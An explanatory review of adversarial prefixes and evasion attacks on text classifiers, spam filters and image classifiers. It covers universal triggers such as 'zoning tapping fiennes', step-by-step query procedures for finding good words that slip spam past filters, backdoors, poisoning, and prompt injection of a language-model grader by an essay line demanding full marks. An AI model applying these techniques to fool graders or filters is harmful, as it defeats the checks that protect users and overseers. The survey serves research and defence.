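# Adversarial prefixes: how a few added tokens change a text classifier's score

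## Scores, thresholds and inputs chosen to mislead

An adversarial prefix is a short run of tokens added to the front of a text to make a machine-learning classifier misjudge it. A person should still judge the text as they did before. Text classifiers filter spam, rate reviews as favourable or hostile, judge whether one sentence follows from another, order search results and grade chatbot answers. For some of these classifiers, researchers have found prefixes of one to ten words that turn most correct decisions into errors. The prefix is one kind of adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker alters so that a model gets it wrong while the correct label stays the same. Serious research on such inputs began in 2004 with spam filters.

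### From text to a score

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words in some models and pieces of words or single characters in others. The model has a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens. For each one it stores an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the token in later calculations. For "The film was dull", a word-level model looks up four embeddings and merges them into one vector. The simplest way is to average them. A neural network instead passes them through layers in which the tokens modify one another's vectors, so that "not dull" produces a different vector from "dull". A last layer multiplies each number in the merged vector by a weight and adds up the products. That sum is the score, written f(x) for a text x.

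Training fits the embeddings and weights to examples with known labels until spam mostly gets high scores and legitimate mail mostly gets low ones. It doesn't specify which tokens should count. An adversarial prefix depends on the fact that every token in the input can contribute to the sum, including tokens irrelevant to whether the message is spam.

Many classifiers produce a log-odds score s, which can be any real number, and convert it into a probability q with the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2.2 to about 90%, and 4.6 to about 99%. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers, produces a number that doesn't correspond to a probability and is meaningful only when compared with another reward.

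A system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a decision threshold t. For example, a filter might block a message when its score f(x) is at least t and deliver it otherwise. The distance between f(x) and t is the message's margin. If the threshold is 2 and a spam message scores 3.1, its margin is 1.1, and any change that lowers the score by more than 1.1 gets the message delivered.

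The operator picks the threshold, and every choice costs something. Suppose someone tests a filter on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Spam delivered (misses) | Legitimate mail blocked (false alarms) | Margin of a spam message that scores 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2 | 0.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 0 adds four units of margin to every spam message the filter already blocks, so an attacker has to move the score that much further. It also blocks 78 more legitimate messages in every thousand. Most mail filter operators would not accept that, so thresholds in practice often leave a lot of spam with a small margin.

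Engineers usually summarise the trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked as the threshold moves. The area under the curve measures how well the scores separate the two groups. Neither the curve nor its area, when computed on ordinary test mail, shows how far three added words can move a score, so a filter with a nearly perfect curve can still be easy to fool.

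### The attack stated exactly

Let x be a text that the classifier correctly flags, so that f(x) ≥ t, and write p ⊕ x for the prefix p followed by x. The attacker wants a p of at most k tokens for which

f(p ⊕ x) < t, while the correct label of p ⊕ x is the same as that of x.

The prefix has to lower the score by more than the margin. When the attacker wants a high score, as with a search ranker or a reward model, the prefix has to raise the score by more than the margin instead. The same kind of sequence is called an adversarial suffix when it is placed after the text.

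Adding an adversarial prefix to a classifier's input is an evasion attack in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a common reference for the field. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), places evasion at the deployment stage, after training has finished, when the attacker modifies only the inputs the model receives.

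An adversarial input must leave the correct label unchanged, which is harder to ensure for text than for images. With images, researchers can limit how much each pixel changes. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) gives the popular limit for a universal image perturbation as 10/255 of the brightness range for any one pixel, small enough that a person still sees the same picture. Readers can see any added word, so researchers cap the number of tokens and exclude words that would change the correct label. The prefix "amazing", for example, might well make a classifier rate a hostile review as favourable, but it would also add praise to the review.

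In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) excluded every word in a sentiment lexicon from their search, so that the added words would not change a review's actual sentiment. For a classifier of film reviews, the search found the prefix "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding it to favourable reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The three words express no opinion about any film, so the correct label seems to stay the same.

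The assumption that an added word leaves the correct label unchanged looks less safe in the experiments on natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis made one model label 99.43% of the entailed pairs as contradictions. "Nobody a man is sleeping" isn't grammatical English, but a reader could fairly take it as a denial, in which case contradiction is the right label. But "championship", another of the words tested, isn't a negation, and it still reduced accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to under 1% in all three models, so a change of meaning is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

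These prefixes are universal: the attacker finds one p and uses it on every input. Formally, the search looks for the p that minimises

the average of L(ỹ, f(p ⊕ x)) over texts x from some collection,

where ỹ is the label that the attacker wants and L is the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from that label. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to ỹ. It is near zero when the model is confident of the attacker's answer and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. How a search solves this over a vocabulary of discrete tokens is a separate problem.

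A prefix that greatly lowers average accuracy can still fail on a particular text. Even when a prefix flips the label of every text that scores close to the threshold, texts that score far from it can keep theirs, though longer prefixes flip more of them. On favourable film reviews, Wallace and colleagues reduced accuracy to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten. They built each prefix on one set of examples and tested it on another, so a prefix that worked only on the texts it was tuned to would not look universal.

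A universal prefix also lets people without skill or access to a model carry out the attack. Finding the prefix may require both, but whoever finds it can share it, and anyone can paste three words in front of a text.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker picks the tokens depends on what the system reveals. The cases run from the full weights down to nothing at all.

| What the attacker sees | Usual name | How the attacker chooses tokens |
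|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | White-box | Computes gradients, which estimate how each replacement token would change the score |
| Scores for submitted texts | Black-box, score-based | Tries changes and keeps those that move the score the right way |
| Decisions only | Black-box, decision-based | Looks for inputs close to where the decision flips and works from there |
| Nothing | Transfer | Builds the prefix on another model and relies on its carrying over |

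An attacker loses a lot of information when a classifier returns only its decision and not the score. If adding a token lowers the score from 3.1 to 2.8, an attacker who can see the scores knows to keep that token. With only the decision, the attacker would see "blocked" both times and learn almost nothing, and the further the score is from the threshold, the longer they go without useful feedback.

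In most work on text, white-box access means access to the model's weights and gradients, which is all a gradient-guided search needs. Vassilev and colleagues also require knowledge of the training data, and they classify an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as gray-box. They justify studying white-box attackers as a test of the worst case, and they call black-box attacks the most practical.

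Actual attackers may not bother with optimisation. In one case described in the taxonomy, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, none of which required optimisation. White-box results are best read as an estimate of what a capable attacker could do to a classifier, and they provide little evidence of how often anyone tries.

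### Measures of success

The main measure is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack on which the attack succeeds. Some papers use other measures, which give different numbers for the same results. Zhang and colleagues describe two that are common in work on images. The fooling ratio is the share of all inputs whose predicted label changes, and the targeted fooling ratio is the share of all inputs that end up with the attacker's chosen label.

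The film-review result shows how much these measures can differ for the same attack. If "zoning tapping fiennes" turned no wrong answers into right ones, its fooling ratio is 57%, its attack success rate is 66%, and its targeted fooling ratio is 71%, because the last also counts the favourable reviews that the classifier was already getting wrong. A reader who compares 57% from one paper with 71% from another may therefore be looking at two equally effective attacks. The same name can also refer to different measures. In their question-answering experiments, Wallace and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of questions to which the model gives exactly the answer planted in the trigger.

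Any claim that a classifier resists attacks must be reported with its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, because a filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero.

Two other measures of the attacker's effort are the prefix's length in tokens and the number of queries. Longer prefixes work better but are easier to notice. Queries matter when the attacker has to learn by submitting texts, since each one costs money or risks drawing attention. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but most of the methods they list come from work on images, so the figure may not apply to text.

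### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

People often confuse adversarial prefixes with other attacks that use odd strings of words. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which distinguishes these attacks, is still the latest final edition. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9 and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on a user's behalf.

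In data poisoning, an attacker changes the model by inserting or modifying training examples. A spammer who adds words typical of legitimate mail to a message to get it past a finished filter is using evasion. The same words can also be used for poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack that put long runs of them into spam that the filter then trained on. The filter learned to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam and began to block legitimate mail.

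A backdoor is harder to tell apart from an adversarial prefix, because in both cases someone adds a short sequence and the decision flips. To create a backdoor, the attacker plants the association beforehand, for instance by adding a certain phrase to some training texts and giving them all the label that the phrase should later produce. To find an adversarial prefix, the attacker searches for a weakness that ordinary training on ordinary data left in the classifier. Retraining on clean data should therefore remove a backdoor, but there is no reason to expect it to help against prefixes. Writers also blur the distinction by using "trigger" for both the planted phrase and a universal prefix found by search.

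An auditor who finds a phrase that flips a classifier's decisions may not be able to tell from the finished model whether someone planted it. The taxonomy cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The auditor would therefore need to know the history of the training data.

Prompt injection is an attack on systems built around language models that follow instructions. Such a model receives the developer's instructions and outside text through the same channel, so an outsider can put instructions in the text. For example, a student can add a line to an essay telling an automated grader to award full marks. This works when the model interprets the line as an instruction and follows it. A plain sentiment classifier doesn't follow instructions, so prompt injection doesn't work on it, but the words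 "zoning tapping fiennes" still make it misclassify text even though they contain no instruction.

An attacker can use either route against a language-model judge, a language model asked to grade a text, and the distinction between the two is less clear. NIST's definition of prompt injection is based on joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt and doesn't require the input to contain an instruction, so a meaningless string aimed at a judge could count. The taxonomy also lists universal triggers under direct prompting attacks when the target is a generative model, outside its chapter on evasion. A narrower test, paraphrasing the added text, is more useful for explaining why an attack works. An instruction usually still works after paraphrasing, but a string that depends on its exact tokens usually doesn't.

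## Good words added to spam: the attack on linear filters

Many spam filters of the early 2000s gave every word a fixed weight and scored a message by adding up the weights. An extra word simply adds its own weight to the score, so these filters show the attack in its simplest form. Spammers discovered this technique, called the good word attack, before researchers did. They padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and filters let through messages they would otherwise have blocked.

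### A score made by adding

The naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, starts from counts. It estimates from its training mail how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate messages. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a new message with the words w₁ to wₙ is spam:

odds = P(spam)/P(legit) × P(w₁|spam)/P(w₁|legit) × … × P(wₙ|spam)/P(wₙ|legit)

The first ratio reflects how common spam is overall. Each later ratio is above 1 for a word more frequent in spam and below 1 for a word more frequent in legitimate mail. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. The filter is called "naive" because it assumes this even though it isn't true, but it sorted ordinary mail well enough for many products to use it.

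Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score = log P(spam)/P(legit) + log P(w₁|spam)/P(w₁|legit) + … + log P(wₙ|spam)/P(wₙ|legit)

Each term after the first is the weight of one word. (Some versions also count the absence of a word as evidence, but simple algebra folds that into the weights and the threshold.) Here are four words with invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
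|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 5% | 0.5% | +2.3 |
| discount | 4% | 1% | +1.4 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.1 |
| attached | 2% | 6% | −1.1 |

If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first term is zero and the message "pills discount" scores 3.7. With a threshold of 1, its margin is 2.7 and the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" and "attached" lowers the score by 3.2, to 0.5, so the filter delivers the message even though it still advertises pills.

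The programmer Paul Graham observed in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that a spammer can get past a Bayesian filter only by using fewer bad words or adding more good ones. A spammer can remove only so many bad words, because a message that sells pills has to mention the pills somehow. But good words have negative weights in a linear filter, so a spammer can keep adding them until they outweigh any evidence of spam.

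Because the score is a sum of word weights, adding a word changes it by the same amount in every message that doesn't already contain that word. The attacker can therefore reuse one list of good words, and it will work on every message whose score exceeds the spam threshold by less than the list's total weight. This makes the list a universal trigger. It works equally well before or after the text because the filter ignores word order.

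### Whose good words?

Graham didn't think spammers could exploit this. In December 2002 he argued that the words with strongly negative weights are the names of a recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work. These differ between recipients, and a spammer has no way of knowing them.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, tested the idea on his own mail and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. In a later review of the evidence, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reported that when he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies were delivered. He then put a web bug in each message. This is a remote image that the mail program fetches when someone opens the message, so the sender learns that it arrived. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After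 sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

The words he found seem to support Graham's objection. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled people in a February 2004 mailing-list thread, *spam classification breaker*. One participant guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. A spammer would have little reason to send 10,000 messages to learn that about one person, and turning off remote images removes the feedback. The same participant described an easier trick, rarely seen in practice, in which the spammer replies to the victim's public post, quotes the victim's words and adds the spam.

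The objection is much weaker when thousands of people share one filter, as they do at a large mail provider, because the attacker then needs only the words that are good for everybody. Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam message, made 1,000 versions at each length, and tested them on two filters. With 100 common English words, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 random dictionary words it passed none, and even with 400 it passed only 858. CRM114 caught every version, and common words tended to push its score further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggested that it had detected suspicious sequences of words. Critics objected that the test used a single message with few headers, since most Bayesian filters rely heavily on header information. The results still show that a word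 list that defeats one filter may not work against another.

People in the industry used "Bayesian poisoning" to mean both adding good words to get a message delivered, which is evasion, and real data poisoning. Graham-Cumming's review cites a 2004 experiment that trained a filter on spam padded with common words. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. He also tried his own attack, which flooded a filter with one-word spam messages to dilute the weight of every spam word. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat. He also noticed that the companies that said it worked sold non-Bayesian filters, and that those who said it didn't work had Bayesian filters of their own.

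### Filtering as a game

These early tests depended on one person's mailbox or one spam message. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have costs and payoffs, and asked what a perfectly informed spammer would do.

In the experiments, the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it delivers, and loses c for each legitimate message it blocks, where c is 10, 100 or 1,000. Blocking a message therefore has the higher expected score only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + c)/2. The corresponding log-odds thresholds are about 1.7, 3.9 and 6.2.

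The spammer earns 20 for each delivered message and pays 1 for each added word, so up to 20 words are worth adding. A spammer who knows every weight adds words in order of how much they lower the score, until it drops below the threshold. If some changes cost more than others, for example because longer words cost more, finding the cheapest combination is a version of the knapsack problem. This problem is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues gave an approximate method that is fast enough in practice.

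The attack was tested on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Without an attack and with c set to 10, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481.

They then built a filter that accounts for the attack. When a message looks legitimate, this filter works out which spam messages an optimal spammer would have turned into exactly that text, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. But this success depends on the spammer making exactly the changes the filter predicts. Their equations imply that the calculation would miss a spammer who added a few more good words than necessary, since an optimal spammer would never have added the extra words.

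Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play many rounds, with the spammer in each round attacking a model trained on the filter's latest decisions. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once certain good words became common in spam, they stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became rare in spam again and regained their effect.

### Learning a filter's weak points from yes-or-no answers

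Real spammers don't know the filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who can only send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. The spammer starts with the spam they want to send, which the filter blocks, and any message the filter delivers. They then try to find a version of the spam that gets through with as few words added or removed as possible.

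Lowd and Meek's method starts from the delivered message and counts each word that differs from the spam as a change. It tries undoing the changes one at a time and keeps each reversal if the filter still delivers the message. When it can't undo any single change, it tries to replace two changes with one new change, and it continues until neither step helps. They proved that the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Roughly, if a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its best change would be worth more than the two weakest current changes combined, so the method would have found that swap and continued. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words.

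The proof is notable because such a filter is hard to understand fully. When features are either present or absent, deciding whether a given word can ever affect a decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The spammer doesn't need to solve this problem, because finding a disguise that makes few changes to the message requires only partial knowledge of the weights.

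Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters trained on Hotmail messages, with 23,000 English words to choose from. The median disguise took 23 changes for a naive Bayes filter and 10 for a maximum entropy filter, and in the worst case the method used 50% more changes than necessary. But it needed a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Limiting the search to the 1,000 most common words reduced those figures to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the search failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the two messages never changed the filter's decision.

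### Half a million Hotmail messages

A spammer sending millions of messages would rather reuse one list of good words than disguise each message separately. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek measured how long such a list has to be.

They trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May 2004. The filters used almost 290,000 features, including every word that occurred often enough and many facts from the message headers. Everyone shared the same filter, so Graham's point about personal vocabulary didn't apply.

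A maximum entropy filter also adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold. With two classes and features that are either present or absent, it is the same as logistic regression. Maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, whereas naive Bayes sets each weight from the frequencies of that word alone. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that the filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a rate they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. They also briefly tried thresholds that blocked only 5% of legitimate mail and found the filters easier to attack, as expected with smaller margins.

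To compare the filters, the weights were rescaled so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.05 then removes 5% of that excess, and 20 such words bring the score down to the threshold. The message is then delivered, because these filters block only scores above the threshold. Half of the blocked spam scores 1 or less above the threshold, so the same 20 words get half of it delivered. A message 0.4 above the threshold needs only eight such words, and one 2.5 above it needs 50.

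Lowd and Meek first considered a spammer who has to choose words without testing them. Adding random dictionary words raised a message's spam score on both filters. A typical one had a slightly positive weight, so 132 of them would have pushed a message one unit further above the naive Bayes threshold. Spammers had been padding their mail with random words for some time, and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam. Words that are frequent in ordinary English helped, but the spammer would have needed at least 845 of them.

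Picking words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and anyone could do this with a public spam archive. With the best source of words for each filter, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. The best source against naive Bayes was a set of 1987 Reuters news articles, but the same source would have required 735 words against maximum entropy. The best source against maximum entropy was a set of 1992 Usenet posts, which was the worst one against naive Bayes. A spammer who couldn't test the lists wouldn't know which one to use. These numbers are best read as estimates, because Lowd and Meek calculated them from the filters' weights and didn't count delivered messages.

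### Finding good words by query

A spammer with an account on the same mail service can test words on the filter, but most spam messages score too far from the threshold for one added word to change the decision. Lowd and Meek solved this by first building a message that sits almost exactly on the threshold:

1. Take one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks.
2. Change the delivered message one word at a time. First remove words that the blocked message doesn't contain, then add words that only the blocked message contains. Submit the result after every change.
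3. Stop when the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, and the threshold lies between them.
4. Add one dictionary word to the version that was just blocked and submit it. If the filter delivers it, the word is good, so keep it.
5. Repeat the fourth step with other words until the list is long enough.

The barely blocked message's score can't exceed the threshold by more than the last change raised it. If that change moved the score from 0.01 below the threshold to 0.02 above it, adding any word with a weight below −0.02 will flip the decision on its own. The spammer can therefore test whether a word's weight is that low by adding it and checking whether the message gets through. The procedure can fail if the last change involved a word with a very large weight, because few other words can undo it, but the spammer can then start again with a different pair of messages.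 Later attacks without access to the model also search near the threshold, because a small change there can flip the decision.

This version, called First-N, accepts any word that is good enough. A more thorough version, Best-N, looks for the strongest good words. It also collects spam words by testing which words get the barely delivered message blocked. It then adds a spam word and a good word together to the barely blocked message. If the filter delivers the message, the good word is stronger than the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words narrows the list to the best candidates.

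These are the numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked spam delivered:

| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Backfires (0) | Backfires (0) |
| Frequent English words, best source | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequent in English but rare in spam, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
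| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Sending 60,000 queries makes more sense against a large target than a small one. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable if they got 10 million spam messages delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. First-N often needed fewer queries than its average. In over 60% of runs, it found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 queries.

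### Why the more accurate filter was easier to attack

The maximum entropy filter caught more spam than naive Bayes, but adding nine words was enough to get half of the spam it blocked past it. Good features had about the same average weight in both filters, −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy, so the average doesn't explain this weakness. The most negative weight, however, was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. Training all the weights together lets the filter rely heavily on a few very informative features, which probably helps its accuracy but also gives an attacker a few powerful words to find.

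The attacker has to be able to find good words. Without queries, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat than the other filter, though neither was safer against every attacker. An attacker without queries needed fewer than 300 words from any of the four sources to beat naive Bayes. A spammer could approximate its weights from public texts by comparing a word's frequency in ordinary English with its frequency in spam, which is almost exactly how naive Bayes calculates them.

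Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have made the filter harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary mail.

### What retraining achieved

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their test messages into two halves of 5,000. In the first half, they added random words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message until it got past the filter, and left the message unchanged if 100 words weren't enough. They then retrained the filters on the original data plus several copies of these 5,000 messages, and tested them on the second half.

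Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when attacked with the First-N word list and 87% less with the Best-N list. The maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99.7% less with either list. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam under attack as they had before the attacks, and they were no less accurate on unmodified spam.

The recovery is striking, but the retrained filters faced the same kind of attack they had just trained on, with the same word lists, and the spammer couldn't search for new words against them. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, and they called the experiment preliminary. When Dalvi and colleagues let their simulated spammer respond to the retrained filter, good words that had lost their value regained it. Filters therefore have to be retrained regularly, and this works only as long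 as they change faster than spammers can find new word lists, as Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped they would.

### From linear to neural filters

The attack also worked on filters other than Hotmail's. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, repeated it on 36,674 messages from a public collection, using naive Bayes, logistic regression and a support vector machine, another common linear classifier. They added 500 good words to half of the spam messages. The share of all spam that the filters caught fell from about 98% to between 50% and 57%. Since the other half of the spam was unaltered, a result near 50% means that almost all of the altered messages got through. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used, so roughly 50 words were enough to cause the drop. Filters that counted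 only spam words were immune, though they caught less spam to begin with.

Newer filters use neural networks, which don't simply add up fixed word weights. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can trained six such filters on three public mail collections in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025). On the Enron collection, which combines email from the energy company's employees with spam from other sources, the filters classified 97% to 99% of unaltered messages correctly.

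In their study, the attack most like a good word attack added a legitimate sentence to each spam message, and it did fairly little. Five of the six filters kept an accuracy of 91% or more, and the published counts for the sixth, a convolutional network, are inconsistent. Accuracy somewhat understates the damage, because only about half of the test messages were spam and the attack can't affect the rest. The result is weak evidence that neural filters resist good words, because the attackers added only one sentence and didn't search for the words that would work best on each filter. The three-word prefixes of Wallace and colleagues show how much such a search can achieve against neural classifiers.

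Changing the words already in the message lowered accuracy far more. Hotoğlu and colleagues scored every word by submitting it alone to one of the filters, an LSTM (a network that reads text in order). They then replaced the most telling words with a marker for an unknown word. Accuracy fell to 55% for both the LSTM and DistilBERT, a small language model trained on general text before it learned to filter spam. The other four filters stayed between 76% and 89%. This is Graham's other route, using fewer bad words. As he would have expected, a message without those words may no longer sell anything. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that verifying whether an altered message is still spam is hard.

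For most of the filters, accuracy fell furthest on messages that no one had optimised to evade them. Hotoğlu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, to write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages. Five of the six filters classified fewer than half of them correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the sixth, DistilBERT, got 71% right. The filters were trained on the Enron collection, and the researchers describe all three of their collections as relatively outdated. The failures may therefore owe as much to changes in email since those messages were collected as to any disguise in GPT-3.5's wording.

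## Adversarial examples in image recognition and the explanations offered for them

In a neural network, the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. An attacker therefore can't rely on a fixed list of weights, as a spammer can with a linear filter, and has to work out the effect again for every text or picture. Researchers solved this problem first for malware detectors and then for image classifiers. Most theories of why adversarial examples exist come from work on images, and only parts of them apply to text.

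### Following the gradient

The solution uses the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, how fast the score changes as that number increases. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. In a neural network, it varies with the input, but backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can calculate it in a single pass.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted online in 2017) builds an evasion attack on this idea. The attack takes a file that the classifier flags, moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, up to a limit on the total change. It lowers the score as far as it can, because an operator could catch files that score just under the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly.

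One gradient-based attack targeted detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Deleting an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, much as a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email. With thresholds set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. A linear detector's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the strongest weight.

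The search stalled against neural networks because far from the threshold their score was almost flat and the gradient close to zero. This at first made them look much harder to fool. When Biggio and colleagues also rewarded changes that made the file resemble known harmless files, the search resumed and many more files got past the detector. An attacker without access to the detector did almost as well by training a copy on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

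Later malware papers, such as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), credit this work with anticipating adversarial examples for deep networks. But anyone who looked for the changes to the PDFs could see them, and the subject became famous because of changes that were invisible.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes a network give x + r the label l. Their method minimises

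c·|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where the first term penalises large changes, the second penalises any output other than l, and c sets the balance between them. The pixels of x + r must stay within the normal brightness range.

The search succeeded on every image and network tested. After small changes to a set of unrelated pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled them all "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

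The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Random changes as small as adversarial ones do not affect the classification. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a small network misclassify every image. Random noise about 16 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

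Some of these directions also work on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of two similar networks and tested them on the other, which gave error rates of 6.6% and 20.3%. These rates are low, but stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which is hard to explain if each network has its own accidental flaws. Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless pictured adversarial examples as small, improbable "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling would almost never hit.

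### The linear argument

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than pockets, and that they exist because neural networks behave too much like linear classifiers.

Take a linear classifier with the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and let the attacker change each input xᵢ by an amount ηᵢ that is no larger than ε in either direction. The score changes by

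w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

No term in this sum can be larger than ε|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when ηᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ. The largest possible increase is therefore

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·n·m,

where m is the average absolute weight. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. The limit ε on each pixel doesn't depend on how many pixels there are, but the change in the score is proportional to n.

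For example, suppose a greyscale image has 100 × 100 pixels with values from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.02, or about five brightness steps out of 255. The score can move by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. If it is a log-odds score of 1.5, it falls to −0.5, and the probability drops from 82% to 38%. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is ε × √n × 0.01, which is only 0.02. The table repeats the calculation for three image sizes:

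| Image | Inputs | Shift along the signs of the weights | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 100 × 100, greyscale | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 30 | 0.08 |

This explains why random noise does so little harm. The growth with image size is less certain, because it assumes that the weights stay the same size. If the resolution of a picture doubles, each pixel becomes four, and a classifier that divides every weight by four gives the same scores. The sum of the absolute weights is then unchanged, so the attacker gains nothing. Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on what networks learn from them.

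For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the network's loss on the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. It takes one gradient and one step, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues needed a long optimisation for each image.

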